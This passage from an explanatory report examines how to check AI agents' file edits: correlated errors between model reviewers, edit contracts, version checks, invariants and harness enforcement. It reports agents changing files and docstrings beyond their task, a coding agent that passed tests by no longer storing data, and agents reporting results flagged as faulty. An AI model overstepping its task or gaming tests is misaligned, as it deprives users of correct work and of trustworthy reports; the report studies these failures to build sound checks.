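Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how many errors get past both a writer and a reviewer. Let *b* be the chance that the writer makes an error in a particular case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Both vary from case to case. The average chance that an error gets through is

*P* = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E means the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases where the writer tends to make them.

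Suppose that half of an organisation's ledgers are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the writer makes an error 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of errors, so 0.1% of jobs end with an undetected error. On hard ones, the rates are 18% and 35%, so 6.3% of jobs do. The overall rate is the average of the two, 3.2%. Multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average miss rate (20%) gives only 2%, because it leaves out the covariance between the two rates, which adds 1.2 points.

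The review is still worth having in this example, because 10% of jobs would contain an error without it. But it performs noticeably worse than one would expect from the two average rates, and someone who tested the models separately would not discover this.

#### How often models make the same mistakes

Models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that pairs chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time when both were wrong. A majority vote of 15 models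 in that study got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Several studies express the effect as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found similar losses in larger panels.

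| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three frontier models, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families, Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Panel for product labels, *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last column measures how much information the votes contain but doesn't directly predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel barely matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two others. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

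Choosing a model from another company may not help much. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with one another (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate, so they are not obviously better reviewers. Adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models still raised the majority vote's accuracy, from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first dataset, though, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better by themselves, with 93.3%.

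Using the *same* model as writer and reviewer does seem a bad choice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are also biased towards accepting wrong answers from their own model family.

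#### Tests closer to reviewing an edit

Most of these studies use questions with a fixed set of answers, which is quite different from comparing two versions of a file. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary review. The models reviewed 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

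Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have missed about 54 errors and found about 64% of the total. In fact, the pair missed 65. So a different model helped, but less than an independent reviewer of the same quality would have.

Even this may not show that difference is what matters. The mixed pair found only slightly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, and the gap could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete, and Song could not check them against the model's raw output. Because the errors were planted, Song's test doesn't allow the comparison Ghanem suggests, between how often a reviewer misses the writer's own errors and how often it misses errors from elsewhere.

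Redundancy can still be worthwhile when errors overlap. In the experiment with interceptor programs, Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But majority voting among groups of three programs still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected from independent failures. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of that expected from independent failures.

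None of these studies measures how often a second model would miss a 1,240 that had become 1,420. A reviewer with the original ledger might catch it easily, since it only has to compare two numbers. There is also no obvious reason a random copying slip would fool both models. A misunderstanding of the task seems more likely to fool both. Many of the shared failures that Ron and colleagues traced came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If a user's instruction is ambiguous, two models may well misread it in the same way.

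It is better to check an agent's edits with a different kind of process than with another model. After the workshop, Clark and Wilson called having two people perform the same operation the "most primitive" form of separation, and the workshop group on this topic considered it stronger to reach the result by two different processes. A short program that compares every ledger entry before and after an edit can have bugs, but there is little reason to expect it to miss a wrong digit because the digit looks plausible, as a language model might. Ghanem likewise argues that ordinary analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the types of error they cover.

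### Does a human reviewer restore independence?

A person could review the agent's work for errors that no program covers. People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli's study also rates human annotators as more independent than models, but it defines the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so it doesn't count mistakes that most of them share.

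People do make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1986, in which 27 programmers wrote the same interceptor program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The larger problem, as Ghanem points out, is that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Ghanem also cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

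A reviewer's independence from the agent helps only if the reviewer also finds errors. In Ghanem's formula, a person who approves everything without reading it has *t* = 1 for every edit. A constant has no covariance with anything, so this reviewer counts as independent of the agent, despite catching nothing. If approval fatigue leads a reviewer to read only one request in five, and they catch 90% of the errors in those, they catch 18% overall.

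The most realistic reviewer is perhaps a person who skims. They would probably notice an empty file but miss a plausible wrong figure, which is the kind of error strong models mostly make.

One remedy is to have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the agent's. For an important payment, the reviewer could type the amount from the invoice, and a program could compare it with the agent's figure. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so it makes sense only for a small number of records.

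Clark and Wilson's purchasing example suggests a better use of a person's time. The employee who records deliveries checks what arrived instead of rereading someone else's entries. A gate or a second model can't do this if it has only the ledger. In error D, that employee would only need to report that there are no chairs, without having to spot anything suspicious in the files.

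## Can an agent's edit be confined to what was asked?

Software can limit which files an agent changes and how many lines it changes, and can require certain text to stay, but those checks don't ensure that the new text is right. They work best for small edits to long documents, where nearly everything should stay the same. They help much less with the ledger task, because the agent has to write every line of the new files.

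### Why file permissions are too coarse

An agent with permission to write to a file can change any line of it. In Claude Code, a user can allow edits to a single folder or file, but Anthropic's rules match file paths, not passages within a file. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, describes a broader default mode that lets the agent edit anything in its working folder.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took functions from real Python projects, removed the code but kept the docstring (a written description of what the function does), and asked agents to complete them. Across ten combinations of agent and model, the agents changed an unrelated file in at most 3.2% of runs and altered the docstring in 2.2% to 59.3%. File permissions could have blocked the changes to unrelated files, but not the changes to docstrings, which were in the files the agents had to edit.

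Many of those altered docstrings may be harmless, and the models are from 2025. File permissions also look more useful in other tasks from the same benchmark. When agents had to delete files or move functions between files, one combination changed unrelated files in 21.5% of runs.

In security, *least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting permissions for each task to 1975. Companies based permissions on job roles instead, because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out new permissions each time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent access to an extra file when the work requires it and withdraws the access afterwards. While the access lasts,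 though, it can cover far more of the file than the task needs.

Telling an agent what it may touch can greatly reduce its out-of-scope actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave four agent products 500 harmless tasks, in versions with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. But users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, and even when they do, nothing forces the agent to comply. An edit contract moves the statement from the prompt into software that can block the edit.

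### What an edit contract contains

An *edit contract* is a machine-checked statement of what one particular edit may change and what it must preserve. In REVGUARD, Chen and colleagues write it as

*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*)

One test task uses a paper written in LaTeX, a system in which authors type formatting commands into plain text. The user wants the title changed from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper", with the author and the body left as they are.

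| Part | Meaning | In the title example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | The version of the files that the contract applies to | The version the agent read |
| *R* | The files the edit reads | Not specified |
| *W* | The files the edit writes | main.tex |
| *A* | The files the edit may change, which must include all of *W* | main.tex |
| *B* | The largest number of lines the edit may change | 2 |
| *P* | Exact pieces of text that must survive, each tied to a file | The author's name and two section labels |

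The budget is two lines for a one-line title, presumably because replacing a line counts as removing one and adding one.

Each limit stops a different error. Editing a second file violates *A*, rewriting a section exceeds *B*, and deleting the author's name violates *P*. The rest of the body isn't in *P*, so only the budget *B* protects it. An agent that uses both lines of the budget on the title can't edit anything else without exceeding *B*.

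However, the contract doesn't require the agent to edit the title. In one run, an agent had to change the section heading "What is Deep Learning?", but changed the same phrase in a comment instead. REVGUARD accepted the edit because it stayed within two lines and left the protected text alone. The benchmark's own test of the finished document then showed that the heading had not changed.

### From instruction to commit

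REVGUARD uses language models to write the contract and ordinary software to enforce it:

1. **Compile.** A model turns the user's instruction into a draft contract. Software rejects the draft if, for example, it protects text that isn't in the file, and the model gets one chance to repair it.
2. **Review.** A second model reads the instruction, the files and the draft, and proposes a corrected contract.
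3. **Install.** A program combines the two by fixed rules. It keeps the draft's protections unless one of them would block a replacement the user explicitly asked for.
4. **Stage.** The agent makes its edit apart from the real files. It can't loosen the contract while an edit is waiting.
5. **Preview.** A program checks the edit against the contract and computes an identifier from the original files, the contract and the edited content.
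6. **Commit.** The agent asks to save the edit under that identifier. If the edit or the underlying files have changed since the preview, the program refuses.

The last two steps ensure that the version REVGUARD checks is the version it saves. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness with a similar rule. Approval applies to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content, so any later change cancels the approval.

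Like the certified gate under Clark and Wilson's rule C5, REVGUARD treats the agent's output as untrusted. However, the contract describing the permitted change comes from two models instead of the user or a trusted program. One model compiles the contract and the other reviews it, and both can misread an instruction in the same way as the agent. In the main test, the agent always used the same model as one of these steps, because it ran on either Claude Haiku 4.5, which compiled the contracts, or GPT-5 mini, which reviewed them.

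The contract also covers only edits that go through REVGUARD, so an agent with an unrestricted shell could bypass it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file rules similarly don't apply to a Python script that opens files itself, and recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Staging changes in the filesystem, as YoloFS does, also covers such scripts.

### Lost updates

A *lost update* occurs when one editor accidentally overwrites the work of another who was editing at the same time. This happens when an agent saves an old copy of the paper with a new title and erases a co-author's revision.

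Binding an edit to a version prevents this. Suppose the agent reads version 17 and the co-author then saves version 18. When the agent tries to save an edit based on version 17, the software detects that the file has changed and rejects the save. The agent can then read version 18 and change the title there, which keeps the co-author's revision. IETF's *RFC 7232* (2014) describes a similar protection that web servers have long offered, in which a client attaches a condition to its change and the server tests the condition before applying the change.

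A refusal is more useful if it shows the agent what has changed. When the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) refuses an edit, it sends the agent the file's current content and a list of the differences. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

The harness has to keep track of the version itself, because a model can get the number wrong. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with three small models that proposed operations such as restarting a job or deleting stored data. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had seen. If the version a model gives happens to match the new one, an outdated edit passes the check. Unsafe writes were allowed in 4.9% of decisions when the check relied on the models'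 version numbers, and in none when it relied on the harness's own record.

Version checks also block a lot of harmless work. In database tests by Zheng and colleagues, the check blocked the agent's action in 80% of cases where the concurrent change didn't matter. They also tried checking only the facts that made the action safe, such as whether a set of data was still approved for release. This blocked none of the harmless cases and allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions it covered, but it missed all five extra hazards that nobody had listed. For documents, where it is hard to list every fact an edit depends on, refusing the edit and retrying is probably the safer default. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes telling the agent about a possible conflict and letting it repair only the affected part. This saves work, but it relies on the agent to recognise which part is affected.

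Claude Code's Edit tool checks the passage instead of the version. According to Anthropic, it can edit a file that has changed since the model read it if the old passage still appears exactly as expected, and only once. This prevents the lost update in the title example, because the tool replaces only the title and leaves the co-author's revision alone. But the tool can still apply an edit based on outdated information. Suppose an agent adds up the ledger's five payments to correct a wrong total, and someone enters a sixth before the agent saves. The total line still matches, so the tool writes a sum that is now wrong. The tool reports that the file contains other changes, but only after making the edit.

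### Tests with injected faults

Chen and colleagues tested REVGUARD on LaTeX templates. The main test covered 12 tasks, two editing models and three kinds of contract, with two runs of each combination, for 144 runs in total. The contracts were either compiled by a model, compiled by a model and then reviewed, or written by the people who wrote the task. For each task, the benchmark introduced a deliberate fault before the commit, such as removing a protected subsection. No injected fault reached the final documents, and 136 runs completed the requested edit. A run cost about eight cents on average.

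These results show that the enforcement works on faults the contracts cover. They don't measure how often agents make unintended edits on their own, because the researchers chose the faults to test particular protections. The test also had only 12 distinct tasks, so its 144 runs provide less evidence than runs on 144 different tasks would.

A larger test used 30 tasks, three editing models and five methods, again with two runs of each combination, for a total of 900 runs. The team added a comparison with Git, the version-control system most programmers use, after the paper's reviewers asked for it.

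| Method | Edit completed | Faults committed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the existing content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Compiled contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Compiled and reviewed contract | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The comparison gives contracts an advantage, because the patching methods and Git had no description of what to protect. Whole-file replacement also produced no faults, but it finished so few tasks that this is little reason to use it.

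The 900-run test was formally inconclusive, even though the contracts let no faults through. One preregistered condition required complete protection results from all 180 runs with reviewed contracts. In one run, the reviewing model twice specified text to protect that didn't occur in the file because it contained extra escape characters. REVGUARD rejected the contract and made no edit. That left 179 complete results, so the condition failed and the later comparisons counted only as descriptive. The rejection was safe, and it counts against the reliability of setup rather than the protection. A repaired version installed a valid contract in all 48 runs of a follow-up.

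#### What a clean merge shows

Git combines two people's work by comparing both versions with the last one they had in common. If the two people changed different areas of a file, Git keeps both changes automatically, as its documentation explains. A person has to step in only when the changes overlap.

In the added comparison, 176 of the 180 runs reached the merge. All of them merged cleanly, but the merges included 123 faults. Git succeeded in all 36 runs where the only difficulty was someone else editing at the same time, but in only 17 of the other 144. A clean merge shows only that the changes don't conflict, so it can include changes nobody asked for. Git therefore works well against lost updates, but it needs something like a contract to stop an agent from deleting a citation that nobody else was editing.

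### Too narrow or too broad

A contract that is too narrow blocks the edit the user wanted, and one that is too broad lets unwanted changes through. In the main test, agents completed 44 of 48 edits under contracts written by the tasks' authors, compared with 46 under each of the other kinds, including compiled contracts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the task authors' contracts were so tight that agents sometimes gave up.

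The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the difference is only two runs and just one failure clearly fits. In that run, the agent noticed an injected fault and withdrew its whole edit instead of repairing it. By elimination, the other three failures with these contracts were miswritten citation commands or runs that reached the step limit. A tight contract might have used up some of those steps, but the paper doesn't report that.

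Another compiled contract was more clearly too narrow. The user asked to replace a line that contained the title "Dummy title" followed by a comment. The compiling model protected the title and comment as one piece of text, so the contract required the old title to remain. One agent refused the edit. Another inserted the new title and kept the old one in a comment, which satisfied the contract but failed the task.

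Review increased the number of contracts that allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions from 24 to 31 of 48. All 48 protected what the authors wanted protected, both before and after review. However, review didn't lead to more completed edits, and in the larger test agents completed fewer edits with the reviewed contracts.

Line budgets are difficult to set because a large edit isn't necessarily excessive. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took thousands of successful patches by 18 models, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. On a set of real Python bugs, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% were documentation, and a reviewer may well want both. A budget based on the developer's patch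 would reject much of that work.

A larger line budget leaves room for unneeded code. About 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded according to this test, compared with 14% for the developers, and 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved. Small patches can also contain unneeded blocks, so a line budget can't separate them from the necessary changes.

Edits to office files are also hard to confine, because one request can require changes in several places. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a request to correct California's electricity total for one month. The agent has to update a workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions drawn from the total, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states. A contract must therefore allow edits to both files, but if it allowed every edit, it would also permit changes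 to the raw records.

One benchmark checks both the required updates and the content that must stay unchanged. In its 50 simplest tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight times because a hidden worksheet had become visible. A list of protected text wouldn't have prevented this, since no text changed. In another task, an agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value, which was correct but would no longer update when the data changed.

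### A contract for the ledger

A contract is reliable only if the model compiling it interprets the instruction correctly. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls it a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI to turn informal requests into specifications that a program can check. Even "sort the payments by category" could plausibly mean reordering the ledger itself or writing a separate file for each category. If the user wanted separate files but the model compiled the first reading, the contract would permit changes to the original ledger, and REVGUARD would enforce it as strictly as a correct one.

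The user in the ledger example wants separate files, so a correct contract might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| *v* | The version of the ledger the agent read |
| *R* | ledger.csv |
| *W* and *A* | supplies.csv, events.csv and equipment.csv |
| *B* | 8 lines: five payments and a heading in each of the three files |
| *P* | Empty |

*P* is empty because REVGUARD accepts protected text only if it already occurs in the file, and the new files start empty. Someone would have to create these files beforehand, since REVGUARD also requires every file a contract names to exist. Protecting text in the original ledger would add nothing, because the agent has no permission to write there.

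This contract is still useful because it keeps the original ledger intact for comparison, stops the agent from touching other files, and rejects the result if someone updates the ledger in the meantime. But it lets errors A, B and C through. A payment of 1,420 takes up one line, just as 1,240 does, and swapping two payees adds no lines. A smaller budget wouldn't help, because the correct result needs all eight lines.

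The contract can protect more text if the user wants the payments reordered within the ledger. *P* can then contain all five complete rows, because moving a row doesn't alter its text. Each of the three errors would destroy at least one original row, so REVGUARD would refuse the edit. Sorting this ledger takes one move, putting the lunches above the chairs, so the budget can be two lines. Even then, an agent that moved nothing and added two invented payments would pass, because all five rows would survive and only two lines would have changed.

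For separate files, the missing rule is that every payment must appear exactly once in the new files, which a certified gate would check. *P* can't express this rule because each piece of protected text belongs to one file, so the rule needs a separate check on the content.

A contract has a similar gap when the edit is supposed to change a value. If the user asks the agent to correct Birch & Co's payment from 860 to 890, the contract has to allow changes to that line, so it would also allow the agent to enter 980. The contract could specify the new figure when the user supplies it. But if the agent has to find the figure in an invoice, whoever writes the contract has to read the invoice too.

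## Which checks catch a change in meaning?

Comparing every entry before and after an edit catches most changes in meaning, as long as the entries should have stayed the same or changed by a known rule. Checks on a file's format catch almost none. If a record was false before the edit, as in error D, only evidence from outside the files can reveal it.

An *invariant* is a statement about the data that must be true before and after every edit, such as "the payments add up to 5,000". Some of the most useful checks instead compare two versions of the data. For example, checking that every original entry is still there requires a copy of the original.

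### Six kinds of check

Each kind of check compares the edited data with something different. The table applies each kind to the four ledger errors and shows two versions of the last kind because their results differ.

| Kind of check | Example for the ledger | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Every line has a payee, a purpose, a category and a numeric amount | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
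| Internal arithmetic | The payments add up to 5,000 | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Before and after | Every original entry appears exactly once in the new files | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Round trip | A program merges the new files, and the result matches the original | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Behaviour | A budgeting program still reports 2,100 for Supplies, 2,000 for Events and 900 for Equipment | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
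| The world (bank) | Every payee and amount matches the bank statement | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| The world (stock) | Someone counts the chairs | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |

Form checks are easy to run and still worthwhile because they catch truncated files and edits that land in the wrong place. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a tool that rejects an edit when it can't determine where the edit belongs. It silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials. But a wrong payment amount, such as 1,420, would still pass a form check if it were in the right place.

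Behaviour checks run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. Software tests are the usual example, and they cover only the cases someone thought to test. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed the tests. The budgeting program in the table has a similar weakness, since error B moves 180 between two payments in the same category and leaves the category total unchanged.

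Checking the bank statement doesn't catch error D, because the organisation did pay Dale & Sons 900 and the statement has no information about the chairs. The check helps with the other errors only if the organisation made the correct payments before the agent edited the ledger. If the organisation pays from the new files, the statement will show the wrong 1,420 too.

### When the edit should change the values

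Sorting doesn't change any entry, so it is simple to compare the entries before and after. Other edits are meant to change every entry. For example, one task in DELEGATE-52 asks the model to convert a ledger's amounts to euros, so none of the original amounts should remain.

A program can still compare the two versions if it is given the rule. Suppose the agent converts the invented ledger from dollars to euros at 0.90 euros to the dollar. The payment of 1,240 should become 1,116, and the total of 5,000 should become 4,500. If the agent writes 1,161 instead of 1,116, dividing by the original amount gives about 0.94, so the entry fails the check. Checking each entry also catches the converted form of error B, where 1,278 and 612 replace 1,116 and 774 but the total is still 4,500.

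The rate has to come from the user or another trusted source. If the program only tested that all the entries had the same rate, an agent that used 0.80 throughout would pass. The check also needs a tolerance for rounding, because rounding to the nearest cent can change each amount by up to half a cent and the total of five payments by up to 2.5 cents.

A round trip avoids writing a separate rule for each entry, but it needs a reliable way to reverse the edit. If an ordinary program merges the sorted files, any wrong amount remains in the merged file. If the agent does the merging and can see the original ledger, it might copy 1,240 from it and hide the mistake. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using fresh sessions, though they still had to assume that a model would rarely make an error that exactly cancelled an earlier one.

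Some edits can't be undone from the new version alone because they discard information. For example, if an agent reorders a report's sections, the new version doesn't show the old order. Laban and colleagues solved this in DELEGATE-52 by having the model save the original order in a separate file. That doesn't work for changes of style, which have no single inverse.

### A parser for each kind of document

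To compare entries, a program must be able to identify them. The parsers that Laban and colleagues wrote for their 52 domains do this by turning each document into structured data, which the similarity function then compares. Together, a parser and its similarity function serve much the same purpose as a Clark-Wilson verification procedure, although they compare a document with a known original instead of testing it alone.

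The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the similarity score, and tips make up 20%. To calibrate the scores, the researchers removed parts of documents and checked that the score fell in proportion to the amount removed.

They also tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace the parser-based score. They scored 9,851 reconstructed documents with several alternatives, including character-by-character comparison, numerical representations of meaning (embeddings), and AI judges that rated equivalence from 0 to 100. Then they computed the rank correlation between each alternative and the parser-based score, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order.

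GPT 5.4 as a judge did best, with a correlation of 0.63. Its correlation fell to 0.47 on a harder subset of about 4,600 documents, where the new version was within 20% of the original's length. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 40% for the full sample and 22% for the hard subset. The paper's headline figure of at most 25% therefore applies only to the hard subset. That subset is more relevant to silent corruption because a wrong digit doesn't change a file's length.

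Character comparison penalised harmless rewording, while embeddings and AI judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. An AI judge used as a check would therefore tend to miss silent corruption.

This test is somewhat unfair to AI judges. It treats the parser's score as the truth, so any parser mistake counts against the judge. Newer models would also probably do better than GPT 5.4. Rating damage on a scale is harder than answering a narrow question, such as whether any amount has changed, but a short program can usually answer such narrow questions more cheaply and in the same way every time.

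Parsers can also miss changes. For example, a recipe parser that keeps only ingredients, steps and tips could overlook a change to an allergy warning under the title. Someone also has to write a separate parser for each type of document, which is feasible for ledgers and subtitles but much harder for letters.

### Checks for office files

A plain-text comparison would miss much of what is in Word documents and spreadsheets, such as formulas, heading levels and hidden sheets. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 210 editing tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, and each task has its own checking program. The tasks are 50 single edits, 40 combinations of edits, 60 longer jobs on one document and 60 jobs that draw on several documents.

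Each checking program opens the finished file and tests whether its internal structure is right, whether it contains the required text, and whether specified parts outside the task are unchanged. (For plain text, the protected text in an edit contract provides the last test.) In one Excel task, the agent must total the costs for Maintenance and Operations. The program recomputes both totals from the workbook and requires each total's cell to contain a formula. An agent that types the correct total, 9,125, fails because that number won't update when a cost changes.

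The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. It passed 64.8% without the guidance and 13.8% with a restricted set of document tools and no shell. Averaged over its harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of single edits and 23.7% of jobs involving several documents. Excel was the easiest format for single edits and the hardest for longer jobs, where the average pass rate across all models and harnesses was 5.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the close dependencies between parts of a workbook, which mean a local error can spread through the formulas.

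A failed task isn't necessarily a corrupted file, because an agent also fails if it runs out of time or leaves the job half done. The researchers found three common patterns in the failures:

- **Lost state.** The agent makes each local change but loses track of the whole document. In one PDF task, old pages remained and others ended up in the wrong place.
- **Weak verification.** The agent accepts a result that looks right without testing what lies underneath, such as a plausible number where there should be a formula. This was the most common pattern.
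- **Damaged structure.** The agent gets the visible result by breaking something else. In PowerPoint, for instance, it may patch a table's appearance without correctly updating the table itself.

The researchers sorted failures partly by which test had failed, so the mix of failure types depends on what the checking programs test. Still, weak verification is a useful warning about letting agents check their own work. Agents often reread the file after saving it, which can confirm that the file contains 1,420 but doesn't help unless the agent compares that figure with something else.

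#### How good were the checking programs?

Jiang and colleagues compared 128 of their programs' verdicts with those of a human expert, who agreed in 122 cases. The programs wrongly passed three files and wrongly failed three. In one of the wrongly passed files, the agent had put the slides in the right order but also changed their dimensions, which the program didn't test. In one of the wrongly failed files, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the program checked for a page break stored in a particular way.

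The researchers also damaged each of 36 correct files in five different ways, producing 180 damaged versions. The programs caught 174 of them, including all 72 that were missing or unreadable, which any check should notice. They caught 102 of the other 108, or 94%. The researchers chose the damage, so the programs might do worse on errors that agents make.

### What an imperfect check achieves

Even a check that misses some errors can make a large difference over a long job. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each edit has a 5% chance of corrupting the file. The chance that at least one of 20 edits does so is

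1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If checks catch and undo 80% of the errors, the chance per edit falls to 1%, and the chance over 20 edits is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes that every edit carries the same risk, and that an error in one edit doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The results of DELEGATE-52 suggest that the risk is less even in practice. If only half the documents were at risk, at 10% per edit, the chance over 20 edits would be 44% without checks and about 17% with them.

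The calculation also assumes that the 80% catch rate applies to every kind of error. In the ledger example, the balance catches every error like A and none like B, so its catch rate depends on which errors the agent makes. A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, which would lower the risk over 20 edits to about 4%. The balance and the budgeting program are far from independent because both miss B and C, so using both is hardly better than using one.

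False alarms add up in the same way. Althoubi also tested a checker for shell commands, which caught 95.8% of invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. If false alarms are independent, a series of 20 valid commands would trigger at least one 88% of the time. The checker's tests for syntax and for whether the program existed raised no false alarms but caught only half of the errors.

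### A warning is not enough

A check protects the data only if its failure triggers some action. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested this with agents that queried a catalogue of 400 records to count those matching certain conditions. The researchers made the catalogue return wrong counts without an error message, for example by having it ignore one of the conditions.

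Their harness could detect many of these faults without being given the right answer. Suppose an agent searches a catalogue for liver samples from 2020. The number from 2020 plus the number from other years must equal the total number of liver samples. If the catalogue ignores the year and returns 100 for all three queries, the check fails because 100 + 100 is not 100.

Seven open models gave these results when the catalogue was faulty:

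| What the agent or harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|
| No check | 74.0% |
| AI judge without the extra counts, harness blocks what it rejects | 70.8% |
| AI judge with the extra counts, advises the agent | 71.2% |
| AI judge with the extra counts, harness blocks what it rejects | 6.1% |
| Check fails, agent gets a warning | 70.1% |
| Check fails, agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
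| Check fails, harness withholds the count | 1.7% |

The judge was of little use without the extra counts, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. With them, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents usually reported the flagged count anyway when its flags were only advisory. Three newer OpenAI models behaved similarly. Without the check, 70.2% of their answers were wrong, compared with 0.5% when the harness withheld the count.

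These experiments concern faulty sources, not faulty edits, so the percentages may not carry over. But a harness that refuses to save a ledger with a missing entry is probably still safer than one that tells the agent about the problem and lets it decide. Dip and colleagues point out that their system mostly avoids wrong answers by giving none. Similarly, a harness that rejects a bad ledger prevents damage but leaves the sorting undone. Dip and colleagues' system also can't detect a fault that keeps its equation true.

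### Formal proof

A test shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. A formal proof can show that it has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a proof checker (itself a program) confirms each step. For the sorting task, the property might be

count(*e*, *F*) = count(*e*, *L*) if *e* belongs to the category of *F*, and 0 otherwise

Here *L* is any ledger, *F* is any of the new files, *e* is any possible entry, and count is the number of times the entry appears. A program with this property can't produce errors A, B or C. The altered entry for 1,420 isn't in the original, so it can't be in the new files.

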